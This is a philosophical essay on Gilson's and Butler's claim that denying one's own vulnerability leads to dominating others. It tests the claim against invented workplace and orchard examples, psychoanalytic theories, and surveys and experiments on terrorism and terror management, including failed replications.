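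The master subject relies on what Plumwood calls dualisms, pairs such as reason and emotion, mind and body, culture and nature, or male and female, in which one side ranks above the other. Dualisms exaggerate the differences between the two sides and hide what they share. The master places himself on the higher side and puts whatever reminds him of his own weakness on the lower one. Gilson argues that people attach invulnerability to the higher side, along with control, reason and masculinity, and vulnerability to the lower side, along with dependence, emotion and femininity. She sees the master subject as the model of success in today's capitalist societies, a capable, risk-taking man who needs nobody and is usually white.

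David is known for accurate bids, but Elena works out the figures. He presents them in meetings, and while she is well nobody asks who produced them. When she falls ill, it becomes clear that he can't produce a bid without her. He calls her disorganised, which makes his dependence on her look like a weakness of hers. He also divides the office into people who cope and people who don't, forgetting that he was late himself in March, when his daughter had flu.

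A master doesn't have to hide his servants if he can describe their work as something he commands rather than something he needs. An eighteenth-century lord wanted his guests to know that he had a valet to dress him, because the valet was a sign of rank, but he would not have said that he was helpless without him. Beauchemin opens his chapter on Gilson with Aristotle's remark that a great-souled man asks for nothing, or asks only with reluctance, because whoever receives a service is inferior to whoever provides it. Aristotle's ideal man would have owned slaves, but presumably he did not think that their work put him in their debt.

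Aristotle's remark also suggests that the ideal is much older than capitalism. Capitalism may have spread it or changed its form, but it can't be the whole explanation.

Plumwood's model fits some relationships better than others. David has some power over Elena, but she can complain about him or find another job, which a slave could not do. The example shows how a person might hide his dependence by belittling someone, but not that he would go on to dominate her.

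### Risk as a personal failing

In her book, Gilson adds a more recent influence, which she calls *entrepreneurial subjectivity*. People learn to treat their lives as small businesses. They invest in their health and skills, and they are expected to bear the loss if something goes wrong. Hekman explains that such people must both seek and avoid risks. They grow more averse to vulnerability, which they start to see as a character flaw, and they come to regard dangers that everyone faces as private matters.

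Hekman highlights the example of health. People commonly treat being fat or thin as a matter of personal responsibility, and pay less attention to whether someone can buy healthy food where she lives. In David's office, a colleague remarks that Elena never goes to the gym, but nobody asks why only one person in the company can estimate costs. David's director praises him for bidding on a job that was slightly too big for the team, so David gets the credit for a risk that Elena had to work weekends to cover.

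David's remark is suspicious because he didn't look into whether Elena had planned badly. It would be more suspicious if he said the same about everyone who fell ill and never about himself. People are sometimes responsible for their misfortunes, and Elena may have planned badly. If David had checked and found that she had wasted a month, he would not be ignorant of anything.

Hekman considers this the weakest part of Gilson's book. She thinks Gilson never makes clear how entrepreneurial subjectivity is connected to vulnerability, and tries to fit everything under the heading of vulnerability "whether it fits or not". Gilson had made a similar complaint in her 2013 review essay, where she criticised Continental theorists for calling perception, language and much else "violent" instead of explaining what they meant.

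The entrepreneurial person is also in some tension with the fantasy of invulnerability. In her 2024 essay, Gilson writes that people now learn to see themselves as "perpetually insecure and vulnerable" and also as endlessly responsible for their condition. A man who tracks his sleep, takes supplements and insures everything he owns knows that he could be hurt. His illusion, if he has one, is that enough effort would keep him safe. That is closer to a fantasy of mastery. David's remark about planning fits it well, since he says that a well-organised person would have allowed for pneumonia, not that people can't get it.

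### From one kind of ignorance to others

Gilson's boldest claim in *Vulnerability, Ignorance, and Oppression* is that ignorance of vulnerability "underlies and grounds other oppressive forms of ignorance". In her Women in Parenthesis lecture, Pamela Sue Anderson similarly described various forms of oppression as built on the disavowal of vulnerability.

Gilson's argument depends on what she calls disidentification, in which people who don't want to feel vulnerable distance themselves from anyone who reminds them that they are. She illustrates this with a passage by Susan Wendell, a feminist philosopher of disability, which Beauchemin reproduces. Wendell imagines meeting a woman whose pain reminds her that she too will suffer, so she would rather not hear about it. If she can't avoid hearing about it, she avoids the woman. She may even blame the woman, because if the woman could have prevented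 her pain, Wendell can hope to prevent her own. She clings to the differences between them until the woman has become "other".

David goes through the same stages. He decides that Elena's illness was a failure of planning, and he doesn't visit her or ask how she is, so he never learns what her workload was like. His ignorance about himself has made him ignorant about her. If many managers share this ignorance, they will turn down applicants with chronic illnesses and see no injustice in it, because they sincerely believe that reliable people don't get ill.

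Gilson looks for this pattern in racism, rape, unequal access to food and the treatment of disabled people. Beauchemin says that in each case Gilson finds something that could remind better-placed people of their own vulnerability, and argues that they protect themselves by assuming people are responsible for what happens to them. For example, someone who hears about a rape and asks why the woman walked home alone can go on believing that careful women are safe.

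This is a plausible account of why people blame victims, but it doesn't show that ignorance of vulnerability underlies the other kinds. A plantation owner would have had good financial reasons not to think about what his slaves suffered even if he had been at peace with his own mortality. Gilson also relies on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who divided oppression into exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence. Beauchemin observes that Gilson lists these five forms without explaining how each is connected with the denial of vulnerability. Wendell's passage would explain marginalisation best, since it describes people avoiding someone, whereas exploitation usually requires the powerful to keep the weak close.

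According to Beauchemin, Gilson criticizes people who put their vulnerability out of their mind, but makes an exception for those who do it so that they won't suffer even more from the injustices they already face. For example, a cleaner with no sick pay may get through the week by not thinking about what would happen if she hurt her back, and her ignorance doesn't help to oppress anyone else.

### What epistemic vulnerability asks of David

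Gilson's remedy is *epistemic vulnerability*, an openness to being wrong and to being changed by what one learns. Beauchemin lists its five parts. For David, they might go as follows:

- He should be open to not knowing. He could tell his director that he has no idea how long the next bid will take.
- He should be open to being wrong, and should try to enter into other people's beliefs and feelings. He could ask Elena how the weeks before the deadline looked to her.
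- He should put himself in unfamiliar situations in which he is not the expert. He could sit beside Elena for a day and try to do her job. Gilson addresses this advice especially to privileged people, who have had less practice at being out of their depth.
- He should notice how his feelings and his body affect what he is willing to learn. He might ask himself why he gets irritable when Elena mentions the hospital.
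- He should be open to becoming a different person. He may have to give up thinking of himself as the man who is never ill.

The last of these is probably the hardest for David. It also explains why Gilson doesn't think a lecture would cure him. He would readily agree that all human beings are mortal. In the conclusion of her book, as Beauchemin quotes it, she says that people have to experience their vulnerability, because merely acknowledging it won't move them to take responsibility for others.

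Gilson has since given similar advice to fellow philosophers. In *Thinking Through Vulnerability*, she suggests that they treat teaching children or prisoners as a model of what philosophy is. She suggests that they would have to reckon with their own fallibility in places where they lack the mastery they may feel in a classroom. She also worries that writing theory about vulnerability "may be merely academic".

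Beauchemin mainly criticizes this remedy for leaving everyone to do their part alone. Gilson argues that people have strong psychological and social reasons to deny their vulnerability, but then she more or less assumes that they will be willing and able to stop. If David admits his doubts while the director still promotes whoever sounds most certain, he will suffer for his honesty, and his colleagues will learn to hide their own doubts. Beauchemin compares Gilson's proposal with work on epistemic injustice, where the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has argued that individual virtue is not enough and that institutions have to change as well. For example, if David's company trained a second estimator, Elena's next illness would do much less damage, whether or not David had learned anything about himself.

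### Security without invulnerability

Training a second estimator is also a good example of the kind of security Gilson approves of, because the company would do it knowing that estimators fall ill.

Gilson's 2018 article on security is mainly about places. She argues that when people in relatively safe places seek security out of a fear of vulnerability, the result is an "imbalanced reciprocity" with people in more dangerous places, who become more exposed to harm. The same thing can happen inside a company. Instead of training a second estimator, David's firm could hire estimators by the day, without sick pay, and replace anyone who fell ill. This would protect the firm better against late bids but leave the estimators worse off.

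This is why Gilson prefers to call vulnerability a process rather than a quality. The day workers have been made easier to hurt by their contracts, rather than being naturally fragile. Her argument applies only where some people's protection depends on other people's exposure. Many safety measures don't work this way, since a smoke alarm in one house doesn't make the house next door more dangerous.

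By 2024 Gilson had shifted her focus further towards institutions. She now describes her view as "pluralist", meaning that vulnerability is at once universal and unequal, bodily and social, good and bad. It concerns the past as well as the future, because what has happened to people affects what they fear. David avoids his doctor partly because his father had a stroke. Gilson pays particular attention to how people avoid vulnerability, perform it, claim it for themselves or project it onto others.

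In this essay Gilson says that vulnerability is not simply "an experience to avow and a disposition to cultivate", which partly answers Beauchemin's criticism of her earlier remedy. She asks which institutions and relationships make particular people vulnerable, and who gains from them. She argues that some people become more exposed so that others can try to escape dangers that nobody can wholly avoid, or to escape their fair share of dangers that can be divided. The better-off then deny that they depend on the people who carry the extra burden.

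Gilson still thinks an ideal of invulnerability is harmful, partly because those who hold it treat vulnerable people as problems to manage. She cites research by the sociologist Kate Brown, who describes how eleven migrant sex workers in Leeds were deported in the name of protecting vulnerable women. Gilson asks whether social workers, doctors and teachers could instead learn to see themselves as vulnerable alongside the people they serve, and admits that the bureaucracies they work in make this harder.

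## Why would denying one's own vulnerability lead to dominating others?

Butler and Gilson both describe people who deny that they can be hurt and who end up harming others, but neither sets out every step in between. The argument they share runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone is vulnerable, and no amount of power changes this.
2. Some people can't accept that they are vulnerable, so they disavow it.
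3. Illness, loss and other people keep reminding them of it, so they have to keep protecting their picture of themselves.
4. They protect it in four ways. They (a) control whatever could hurt them, (b) treat weakness as something only other people have, (c) hide how much they depend on others' work and care, and (d) shut out suffering that reminds them of their own.
5. In doing these things they either dominate other people or make it easier to dominate them.

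The first step is hard to dispute, and the second is a modest claim because it covers only "some people". The third is more doubtful. A healthy twenty-year-old can go for years without a serious reminder that he could die, and he needs no effort to maintain his illusion. The argument is more convincing for people who are ageing, ill or bereaved, or who plainly live off other people's work.

### An orchard

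Frank, who is sixty-eight and has had a heart operation, owns an apple orchard. He likes to say he built it with his own two hands. Every August twenty pickers arrive from Mexico on visas that let them work only for him. He illegally keeps their passports in his safe because two men once left in the middle of a harvest. He also holds back part of their wages, saying that pickers are like children and would drink the money. He never mentions that the crop would rot within two weeks without them, and in the hottest weeks he stays away from the trailers where they sleep.

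Frank does all four things in the fourth step, but only his control over the pickers' passports and wages is domination in itself, because the pickers can't easily leave or complain. Control is often harmless, as when Frank controls the moths in his trees or takes pills for his blood pressure. It becomes domination when he controls a person who could hurt him but cannot effectively resist.

His remark about children would only be an insult if he had no power over the pickers. Because he does, the remark makes that power look like kindness, and some of the pickers may come to see it that way. The feminist philosopher Marilyn Frye, whom Beauchemin quotes, thought that one of the most efficient ways to secure people's subordination is to convince them that it is inevitable.

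Hiding his dependence helps Frank in a different way. If everyone in the county said that his crop depended on twenty men, the men could ask for more. But a retired clerk who never thinks about the farmers who feed him hides his dependence just as thoroughly without dominating anyone.

Shutting out suffering can even work against domination, because it is hard to control people while avoiding them. It mostly helps domination by letting it continue undisturbed, as when Frank's customers prefer not to know who picked their apples. Butler calls an extreme form of this "derealization", which Beauchemin explains as a process that makes other people's suffering seem unreal, for example when the news presents a war through casualty figures and aerial pictures.

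So control is the only one of the four that can amount to domination on its own. It is also the hardest to explain by denial, because a man who really thought that nothing could hurt him would have no reason to control anyone. Carl, the driver with no seat belt, was careless, as we should expect of someone who feels safe. Denial can lead to control only if the person half knows that he is in danger and this makes him seek power over others. Psychoanalysts have offered several reasons why it would.

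### Contempt for what one needs

The psychoanalyst Melanie Klein thought that people often defend themselves against loss by feeling powerful. The encyclopedia entry *Manic Defenses* traces this idea to Freud, who observed that manic patients behave as if freed from whatever made them suffer. In 1940 Klein added guilt to the explanation. She thought that people who defend themselves this way fear they have damaged or destroyed someone they need. To escape this feeling, they minimize that person's importance and look down on them, while keeping as much control over them as they can. The entry names control, triumph and contempt as the feelings typical of this defence.

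Suppose a patient's analyst is about to go away for August. The patient announces that he has never felt better and that therapy is for weak people. He also asks three times which day she will be back. His contempt lets him feel he doesn't need her, but he keeps asking about her return to try to make sure he doesn't lose her.

This would explain why Frank tries to control people he claims to despise. If the pickers were as worthless as he says, he would have no need to keep their passports.

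In *Notes on some schizoid mechanisms*, Klein (1946) also offered an explanation for why control goes together with treating others as weak. She described infants who split off the parts of themselves they cannot bear and imagine those parts inside the mother, partly to control her. On this account, once Frank has decided that neediness belongs to the pickers, he has to keep watching for it in them.

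A person who controls others need not feel hostile towards them. *Schizoid Anxiety*, a later reappraisal of Klein's idea, argues that people use the manic defence partly to save others from one's own aggression, as well as to control those who seem threatening. This fits a master who sincerely believes he is looking after his servants. Frank may well think he is protecting the pickers from drink.

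The defence need not involve anyone else, though. In the Spanish version of his 1935 paper on it, *La Defensa Maniaca*, the English paediatrician and analyst Donald Winnicott describes daydreams as an omnipotent manipulation of the outside world. A clerk who imagines on the bus ride home that he runs the company can feel powerful without affecting his colleagues. The defence can lead to domination only if the person also has actual power over somebody.

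Klein based her theory on the play of small children and the talk of adult patients, and babies can't tell us whether it describes what they imagine. Even if she was right, her theory poses a problem for the thesis, because she believed that infants have destructive impulses from the start. In her account, denying dependence gives aggression a target but doesn't create it.

### The need to be recognised

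In *The Bonds of Love* (1988), the American psychoanalyst Jessica Benjamin traces domination to a child's early dependence and to his need for recognition from the person he loves most, according to the study guide *Orienting Questions for Jessica Benjamin*. Freud, by contrast, thought domination inevitable because he took aggression to be innate.

A three-year-old builds a tower and wants his mother to admire it. Her admiration is worth having only because she might have been bored, so he needs her to have a mind of her own, which means she can also leave the room. With luck, the boy learns to put up with this, and each of them comes to treat the other as a separate person whose opinion counts. Benjamin calls this mutual recognition.

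If he never learns it, he may grow into a husband who insists on praise and reads his wife's messages. He wants something only a free person can give, but he tries to get it by taking away her freedom. Her praise then means very little to him, because she is afraid to withhold it, so he demands more. This explains lasting domination better than Klein's account does, because it shows why the dominator is never satisfied and won't let his victim go. Plumwood's master, who needs someone beneath him, has much the same problem.

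Gregoratto's *Pathology of Love as Gender Domination* draws on Benjamin to describe gender domination as a one-sided use of power that blocks love's ability to transform people. The husband can change his wife's life but won't let her change his, which is close to what Gilson means by closing oneself off from vulnerability.

In a passage reproduced in *The Bonds of Love, Revisited*, Benjamin treats the breakdown and renewal of mutual recognition as a normal, continuing process. In *Beyond Doer and Done to*, she later described this breakdown as one person acting and the other merely being acted upon. On her view, then, domination would be a breakdown that nobody repairs.

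She also asks why people submit. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Bonds of Love* quotes her phrase that domination is "anchored in the hearts of the dominated". A wife might admire her husband's apparent strength because she dislikes her own neediness. But many people submit for simpler reasons. Frank's pickers, for example, would need their passports back whatever they felt.

Benjamin's theory suits families and couples best. Frank might want his pickers to respect him, but a mining company shareholder who has never met a miner wants the miners' labour and does not need their recognition.

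### Shame and disgust

In 2004 the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum published an account rather similar to Butler's of how people hide from their weakness, which also begins in infancy. A baby can do almost nothing for itself, yet adults come when it cries, so it may alternate between feeling helpless and all-powerful. Getting other people to do things is the first remedy for weakness it learns. Rousseau remarked in *Émile* that a child's first tears are requests, but that they soon become orders if nobody is careful.

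Nussbaum thinks some people never quite give up an infant's desire for omnipotence. According to Metapsychology's review of *Hiding from Humanity*, she traces "primitive shame", the pain of having an inadequacy exposed, to this desire. The reviewer in the Australian Book Review adds that this shame may lead to rage and a wish to make other people feel ashamed instead. In a later book, quoted by Farrell (2013), Nussbaum adopts the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal to accept that one is a limited animal.

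Shame explains why Frank might humiliate a picker who saw him stumble on a ladder, and disgust explains how a whole society could mistreat a group for a similar reason. Nussbaum (2004), in *Hiding from humanity*, argues that people feel disgust at whatever reminds them that they have animal bodies, and that they project this discomfort onto groups who are already vulnerable. She blames such projections for much of the history of misogyny, anti-Semitism and hatred of homosexuals. She considers them irrational because people are trying to be a kind of creature that they are not, and harm others in the attempt.

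Her legal examples show how disgust can become domination. In 1957 an official British report recommended that the law stop punishing sex between consenting men. Lord Devlin, a judge, replied two years later that society may forbid even private conduct if ordinary people find it abominable enough. A man's neighbours cannot arrest him just because he disgusts them, but when legislators follow Devlin's advice, the police can arrest him for what he does at home, and he has little hope of resisting them.

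It is less certain that disgust comes from a wish to be invulnerable. Recoiling from rotten meat protects people from food poisoning, so they would have reason to do it even if they were at peace with being animals. The bioethicist Leon Kass, whose views Nussbaum criticises, points out that people are also revolted by rape and murder, and he considers this revulsion a kind of wisdom. She answers that disgust at a gruesome murder can help us deny that we are capable of evil. Perhaps it can, but a juror may simply be horrified by what happened to the victim. Nussbaum's account is most convincing where people feel disgust at someone who has done no harm, such as a disabled person sitting in a restaurant.

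### Learning not to know

Klein, Benjamin and Nussbaum say a good deal about what follows from disavowing vulnerability. Beauchemin thinks the psychologist Carol Gilligan best explains how people come to disavow it, and he prefers her account to Gilson's. Gilligan calls the process dissociation, in which people keep part of their experience out of awareness because it conflicts with what those around them expect.

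She borrows a distinction from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. A "core self" registers what is happening to the body from moment to moment, while an "autobiographical self" arranges experience into a story. A boy may feel lonely after his best friend moves away and still tell everyone, including himself, that he isn't the sort of person who misses people.

Gilligan relies on interviews and close observation of children, including work by the psychologists Judy Chu and Niobe Way. At about four, boys hug their friends and notice how others feel. At about six, they come under pressure to be "real boys", and they grow less attentive and less able to talk about their feelings. As teenagers, many say they have "buddies" to do things with but no close friends, because they don't need any. Girls tend to face a different pressure, mostly in adolescence, when they find that caring about relationships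 makes them look immature but not caring makes them look unfeminine.

Beauchemin sees several advantages in Gilligan's theory. It concerns a false story about oneself, whereas Gilson had to stretch a concept designed for ignorance about other people. Children learn the story gradually, so nobody has to decide to be ignorant, which avoids the puzzle about the word "willful". The theory can also explain why men and women disavow different things. It suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on each adult's good will, since schools could teach children to recognise feelings and care for others without dividing these skills by sex.

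Dissociation helps explain why people shut out suffering. A boy who no longer notices his own loneliness will probably be slower to notice his sister's. But it doesn't follow that he will try to control her. Gilligan holds that aggression begins when relationships break, yet many people who lose touch with others become solitary instead.

Beauchemin mentions a rival explanation in a footnote, which is that boys soon find out they gain power by distancing themselves from anything girlish. If so, a man who acts tough and bullies his wife may do both because they give him power, and his denial of vulnerability may have little to do with the bullying.

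These theorists also disagree about human nature. Klein took destructiveness to be innate, while Gilligan cites work by the primatologist Frans de Waal and the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy as evidence that empathy and shared childcare go far back in our evolutionary past. The thesis is compatible with both views, because it requires only that people who can't bear to depend on others direct whatever aggression they have towards those they depend on.

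### Stoics and ascetics

Some people have tried to become invulnerable without trying to dominate anyone. The Stoics of Greece and Rome taught that only our judgments and choices are up to us, so a wise person doesn't count the loss of health, money or reputation as a true harm. Epictetus advised his students to remind themselves, when they kissed their children, that they were kissing a mortal. In the fifth century, Simeon Stylites lived on top of a pillar in Syria for more than thirty years and depended on his followers to bring him food.

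A defender of the thesis could reply that the Stoics aren't a counterexample, because they never denied their vulnerability. Epictetus knew that bodies break. This reply supports Butler's claim, which is about denial, but it doesn't help Gilson, who often blames the pursuit of invulnerability itself. She could point to the Stoics' wish to master the body, or to Seneca, who wrote that no one can injure a wise man and who owned slaves. But most rich Romans owned slaves, whatever their philosophy, and Seneca urged masters to eat with their slaves and treat them kindly, though not to free them.

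That omission may be the real danger in Stoicism. Someone who believes that slavery can't harm what matters in a person has less reason to abolish it. The belief is a way of shutting out suffering, but it doesn't give anyone a motive for owning slaves.

The search for invulnerability leads towards domination when somebody refuses to depend on others but won't give up what only others can provide. The argument leaves out the second condition, but we can see why it's needed by comparing Frank with the Stoics and Simeon. They wanted to be safe, and they tried to stop caring about the things that other people could take from them. Frank also wants to be safe, but he wants a good harvest, money and respect too, and other people can withhold all of these. He can be safe and have them only by making sure that nobody withholds them.

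### Domination without denial

Frank's neighbour Ruth runs an orchard of the same size and also keeps her pickers' passports. When a friend asks why, she says, "Because without the pickers I'd be bankrupt by October." She freely admits that she depends on the pickers, and she dominates them because of that dependence.

In other cases, impunity is enough to lead someone to dominate others. A prison guard may hit a prisoner because he is in a bad mood and knows that nobody will punish him. He needn't have any illusions about his own vulnerability, since he really is quite safe there. The philosophers Hume and Hart both saw that people have less reason to hold back when their victims cannot hurt them in return.

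Rulers may also dominate out of fear that they openly admit. Thucydides describes Athenian envoys demanding the surrender of the small island of Melos in 416 BC. They tell the Melians that Athens worries about revolts among its own subjects, who would take an independent Melos as a sign of Athenian weakness. When the Melians refused, the Athenians besieged them, killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Thucydides composed the speeches himself, but the reasoning is plausible.

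Denial is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for domination. We can still claim, more modestly, that among people who depend on those they have power over, the ones who deny this dependence are more likely than the ones who admit it to tighten their control when reminded of it, and slower to loosen their control when it stops being useful. If the government offered Ruth a reliable supply of pickers, she might return the passports the same week, since she kept them only to save her harvest. Frank might not, because returning them would mean admitting that the men had been free to leave him.

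### What would count against it?

Even this modest claim is worthless if a critic can treat both a ruler's fear and his confidence as denial.

Butler sometimes invites this charge. In *Violence, Mourning, Politics*, they write that it is probably best not to regard opposition to vulnerability "primarily as an 'argument'". They later say that we can argue against the ties that bind us to others, but that we would then be denying something fundamental. Butler does accept that people may disagree about how to understand vulnerability and what politics should follow from it, and it would be odd to demand a debate on whether human beings can be hurt. But whether denying vulnerability leads to war or domination is an ordinary question of cause and effect, and doubting that it does doesn't mean someone is in denial.

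One way out is to pay less attention to whether people seem afraid or confident, and more to what they do. Four signs of disavowal could be checked by someone who has never read Butler:

- *Dependence left unacknowledged.* An accountant could work out how much of Frank's income relies on the pickers, and a reporter could look for any mention of them in twenty years of his interviews.
- *Exposure shifted onto others.* Frank has insured his crop against hail, but on the days when hail stops work the pickers earn nothing.
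- *Limits refused.* He turns away safety inspectors and ignores his cardiologist, even when obeying them would cost him very little.
- *Admissions of weakness punished.* He sacks a foreman for warning him that the crew is exhausted. Governments do this on a larger scale. When the Soviet census of 1937 found millions fewer people than Stalin had led the country to expect, partly because of famine, the authorities suppressed the results and arrested the statisticians.

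None of these signs is proof. Ruth also has a financial reason to leave her pickers unpaid in bad weather and turn away inspectors, since both save her money. And shifting exposure and refusing limits are so close to domination that using them to predict it would be partly circular.

The other two signs are more useful, especially when they work against the person's own interests. A greedy owner might play down her need for workers while bargaining with them, but she has no reason to do so over dinner with her sister. She also has good reason to reward a foreman who brings bad news early, since it could save her harvest. Greed is therefore a poor explanation when Frank sacks his foreman and then loses a third of the crop.

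A researcher could then compare owners who have the same power over their workers. One team would rate how openly each owner admits to needing help and how he treats people who report problems. A second team, without seeing those ratings, would find out how free the workers are to complain or leave. The thesis would be wrong about these owners if those who talk like Ruth controlled their workers as tightly as those who talk like Frank, and were no quicker to give up that control.

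## Do surveys and experiments support the link?

Psychologists don't seem to have measured the denial of vulnerability directly, or to have compared people like Frank and Ruth. They have studied how Americans felt after 11 September, how thinking about death changes people's politics, how men react to being told they are feminine, and whether narcissists are more aggressive. Each of these bears on a step of the argument, but other laboratories have often failed to replicate the findings of one of the most relevant bodies of research.

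### Expecting an attack without fearing it

In *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*, Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005) used telephone interviews with 1,549 American adults, conducted between October 2001 and March 2002. They distinguished perceived threat, which was mainly how concerned people were about another attack on the United States, from anxiety, which was mainly how often they had felt anxious, scared, worried or frightened. The two were related (a correlation of .57, where 1 would mean they always rose and fell together), but many people reported a lot of one and little of the other. About 86% were at least somewhat concerned about another attack, yet 47% said the attacks had shaken their own sense of safety only a little or not at all.

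Overall, 72% of those interviewed wanted more military action even if many Americans died. Perceived threat and anxiety had opposite effects on support for war. The researchers estimated the effect of changing one reaction at a time for a politically moderate white man with no party loyalty. Going from low to high perceived threat made him 21 percentage points more likely to support the military action, while going from low to high anxiety made him 14 points less likely. For comparison, the gap between a strong Democrat and a strong Republican was 17 points.

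So among people who expected another attack, those who slept well were more likely to want the war than those who slept badly.

The war's keenest supporters were those who most expected another attack, which fits poorly with the idea that Americans supported the war because they believed nothing could hurt them. But it may fit a subtler version of the thesis. Like Carl, who knew that he could crash, these supporters knew about the danger. They were not much disturbed by it, which looks a little like disavowal.

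But someone can be calm without refusing to accept a fact. A man in Kansas could expect another attack and still sleep well because he thought, reasonably, that terrorists were unlikely to choose Kansas. Anxiety was higher around New York and among people who knew someone killed or hurt in the attacks. Huddy and colleagues explain their result without referring to denial, arguing that anxious people avoid risks and that bombing Afghanistan might provoke terrorists to strike America again.

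The survey gives Butler some support, because the people who felt most vulnerable were less willing to go to war. But they did not become more interested in other people's vulnerability. Anxious Americans wanted their country to play a smaller part in the world, and were no less willing than others to put Arabs and Arab-Americans under special surveillance. They also knew less about Afghanistan and Islam, although they watched slightly more television news. Butler hoped fear would make people ask who else lives with it, and Gilson thinks openness to being affected helps people learn, but this kind of anxiety seems to have had neither effect.

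These findings are correlations, and they come from the aftermath of a single event. The anxiety questions also mentioned "the U.S. response", so opponents of the war might have reported anxiety about the war rather than about terrorists. To check, Huddy and colleagues asked the same people in October 2002 only about their feelings toward anti-American terrorists. Even then, those who were anxious about terrorists were more likely to oppose invading Iraq.

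Other research supports the part about threat, but the effects are smaller. Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* combined about 325 studies with more than 400,000 respondents. Terrorism was associated with more hostility to outsiders, more conservative views and more support for leaders, "to a small but significant extent". The links were stronger in studies from the United States and Israel, and in studies that surveyed people only once. The American figures from autumn 2001 are therefore probably near the top of the range.

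### Anger and confidence

Anger is more likely than fear to be the emotion behind retaliation. Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, studied a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes how people answered from home through their television sets in November 2001, estimating their chances of various kinds of harm in the next year. Fear raised these estimates and made people plan more precautions, while anger lowered both. This was true of the emotions people already had and of those the researchers induced, so anger was probably a cause of the lower estimates. According to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003), angry people also supported tougher policies than frightened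 people did.

This fits Gilson's account of people who react defensively because they can't stand feeling vulnerable, since someone who gets angry feels safer and wants to hit back. But the study doesn't show that people become angry in order to feel safer, and they would hardly need that motive after a mass murder. A woman whose brother died in the towers could be furious without denying that she is vulnerable.

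The finding about anger has held up in later work. *An anger-based framework for understanding terrorism-driven shifts* (2025) reports three experiments with 2,395 people in total, two of them with predictions registered in advance. Anger was the main reason terrorism changed people's political attitudes, and the changes were fairly narrow, in that people did not become harsher about everything.

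Confidence seems to matter too. Holbrook and colleagues (2017), in *Gulliver's Politics*, asked people in the United States and Spain to picture Syrian refugees. Compared with liberals, conservatives thought the refugees were more likely to be terrorists but imagined them as less physically formidable. The researchers traced the second difference to conservatives' greater confidence that their country could stop terrorism by military or police force. They named the pattern after Gulliver, who towers over the people of Lilliput.

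These respondents saw a danger and felt more powerful than it, which is close to what Butler describes. But the researchers did not ask whether this confidence was misplaced, as it would have to be to count as a fantasy of invulnerability. The American and Spanish states are far stronger than a group of refugees, and a conservative who said so would have been right. *The Political Consequences of Perceived Threat and Felt Insecurity* (Huddy, Feldman and Weber) found that most Americans also reported feeling secure after the attacks, and most of them were in very little danger.

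### Reminders of death

Psychologists have used experiments to study what people do when something forces them to think about their vulnerability, which surveys can't show. These experiments are based on *terror management theory*, the nearest thing in psychology to Butler's argument. The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed the theory in the 1980s from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. They argue that humans, unlike other animals, know they will die, and that this knowledge would terrify them if they had no defence against it.

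The theory describes two defences. When people are consciously thinking about death, they push the thought away or persuade themselves that death is a long way off, for example by promising to exercise more. Once they have stopped thinking about death but the thought could still easily return, they cling to their culture's beliefs and their sense of their own importance within that culture, which assure them that something of theirs will last. If this is right, reminding people of death should make them defend their beliefs more fiercely, especially after a short delay.

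In *Deliver Us From Evil*, Landau, Solomon and colleagues (2004) applied the theory to George W. Bush. They suggested that leaders can serve as "embodiments of invulnerability", so a president who seems strong can make frightened citizens feel stronger.

In October 2003, 97 students at Rutgers University filled in a booklet. Half wrote about how the thought of their own death made them feel and what would happen to them as they died. The others answered similar questions about watching television. After filling in a mood questionnaire and reading a short literary passage, they all read a paragraph praising Bush and his war in Iraq. On a scale from 1 to 5, students who had written about television rated the paragraph 2.1 on average, and those who had written about death rated it 4.2.

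The researchers then tried to rule out other explanations. To test whether any unpleasant thought would raise support for Bush, they ran a second version with 74 students in which the comparison group wrote about an exam. Thinking about death or about 11 September still raised support for Bush, and by about the same amount. To test whether thinking about death makes people like any leader better, in May 2004 they asked 157 students at Brooklyn College about either Bush or his opponent, John Kerry. Students who had written about severe pain preferred Kerry, whereas those who had written about death preferred Bush.

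In another experiment, the researchers flashed "911", "WTC" or the local area code on a screen, too briefly for the 46 students to notice. Those shown "911" or "WTC" were more likely than the others to complete word fragments with words related to death, such as "coffin" instead of "coffee" for COFF_ _.

The effects on support for Bush were very large. In each of the two experiments with the paragraph about him, the topic the students wrote about accounted for about 55% of the variation in their answers. It is hard to believe that two questions in a booklet could so strongly influence what people thought of a president they had been hearing about for years.

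Two years later, Pyszczynski and colleagues studied support for killing rather than support for a leader. *Thoughts of Death Increase Support for Extreme Actions* (2006), a press release from the University of Colorado at Colorado Springs, describes their experiments. In Iran, 40 students read statements for and against suicide attacks on American targets. Those who had thought about death became more favourable to the attacks and more willing to consider joining them. At Rutgers, 127 students wrote about death, 11 September or dental pain, then answered questions about using nuclear and chemical weapons and attacking countries that might one day threaten the United States.

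According to the press release, reminders of death or of the attacks increased the Americans' support for such measures, most of all among conservatives. But the psychologist Golec de Zavala, reviewing this research in a paper on religion and hostility, says the overall effect appeared only among the Iranians. Her explanation is that thinking about death makes people hostile only where their own group already approves of hostility. Anti-Western views were normal in Iran, but American students disagreed about the use of force. On this reading, thinking about death does not naturally make people violent, and could just as well make a pacifist more pacifist.

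### When other laboratories tried

Terror management theory became a regular feature of psychology textbooks, and researchers published hundreds of experiments that seemed to support it. Other researchers later began repeating the experiments with far more people.

The best-known replication attempt is Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff's *Many Labs 4*, in which 21 American laboratories tested more than 2,200 people. They repeated a classic 1994 study in which Americans who had thought about death more strongly preferred a writer who praised the United States over one who criticised it. About half the laboratories designed the study from the published description, while the rest followed a procedure developed with some of the original researchers. Neither group found the effect. Across all the laboratories, this preference differed by about 0.07 standard deviations between people who had thought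 about death and those who hadn't, too small a difference to tell apart from zero.

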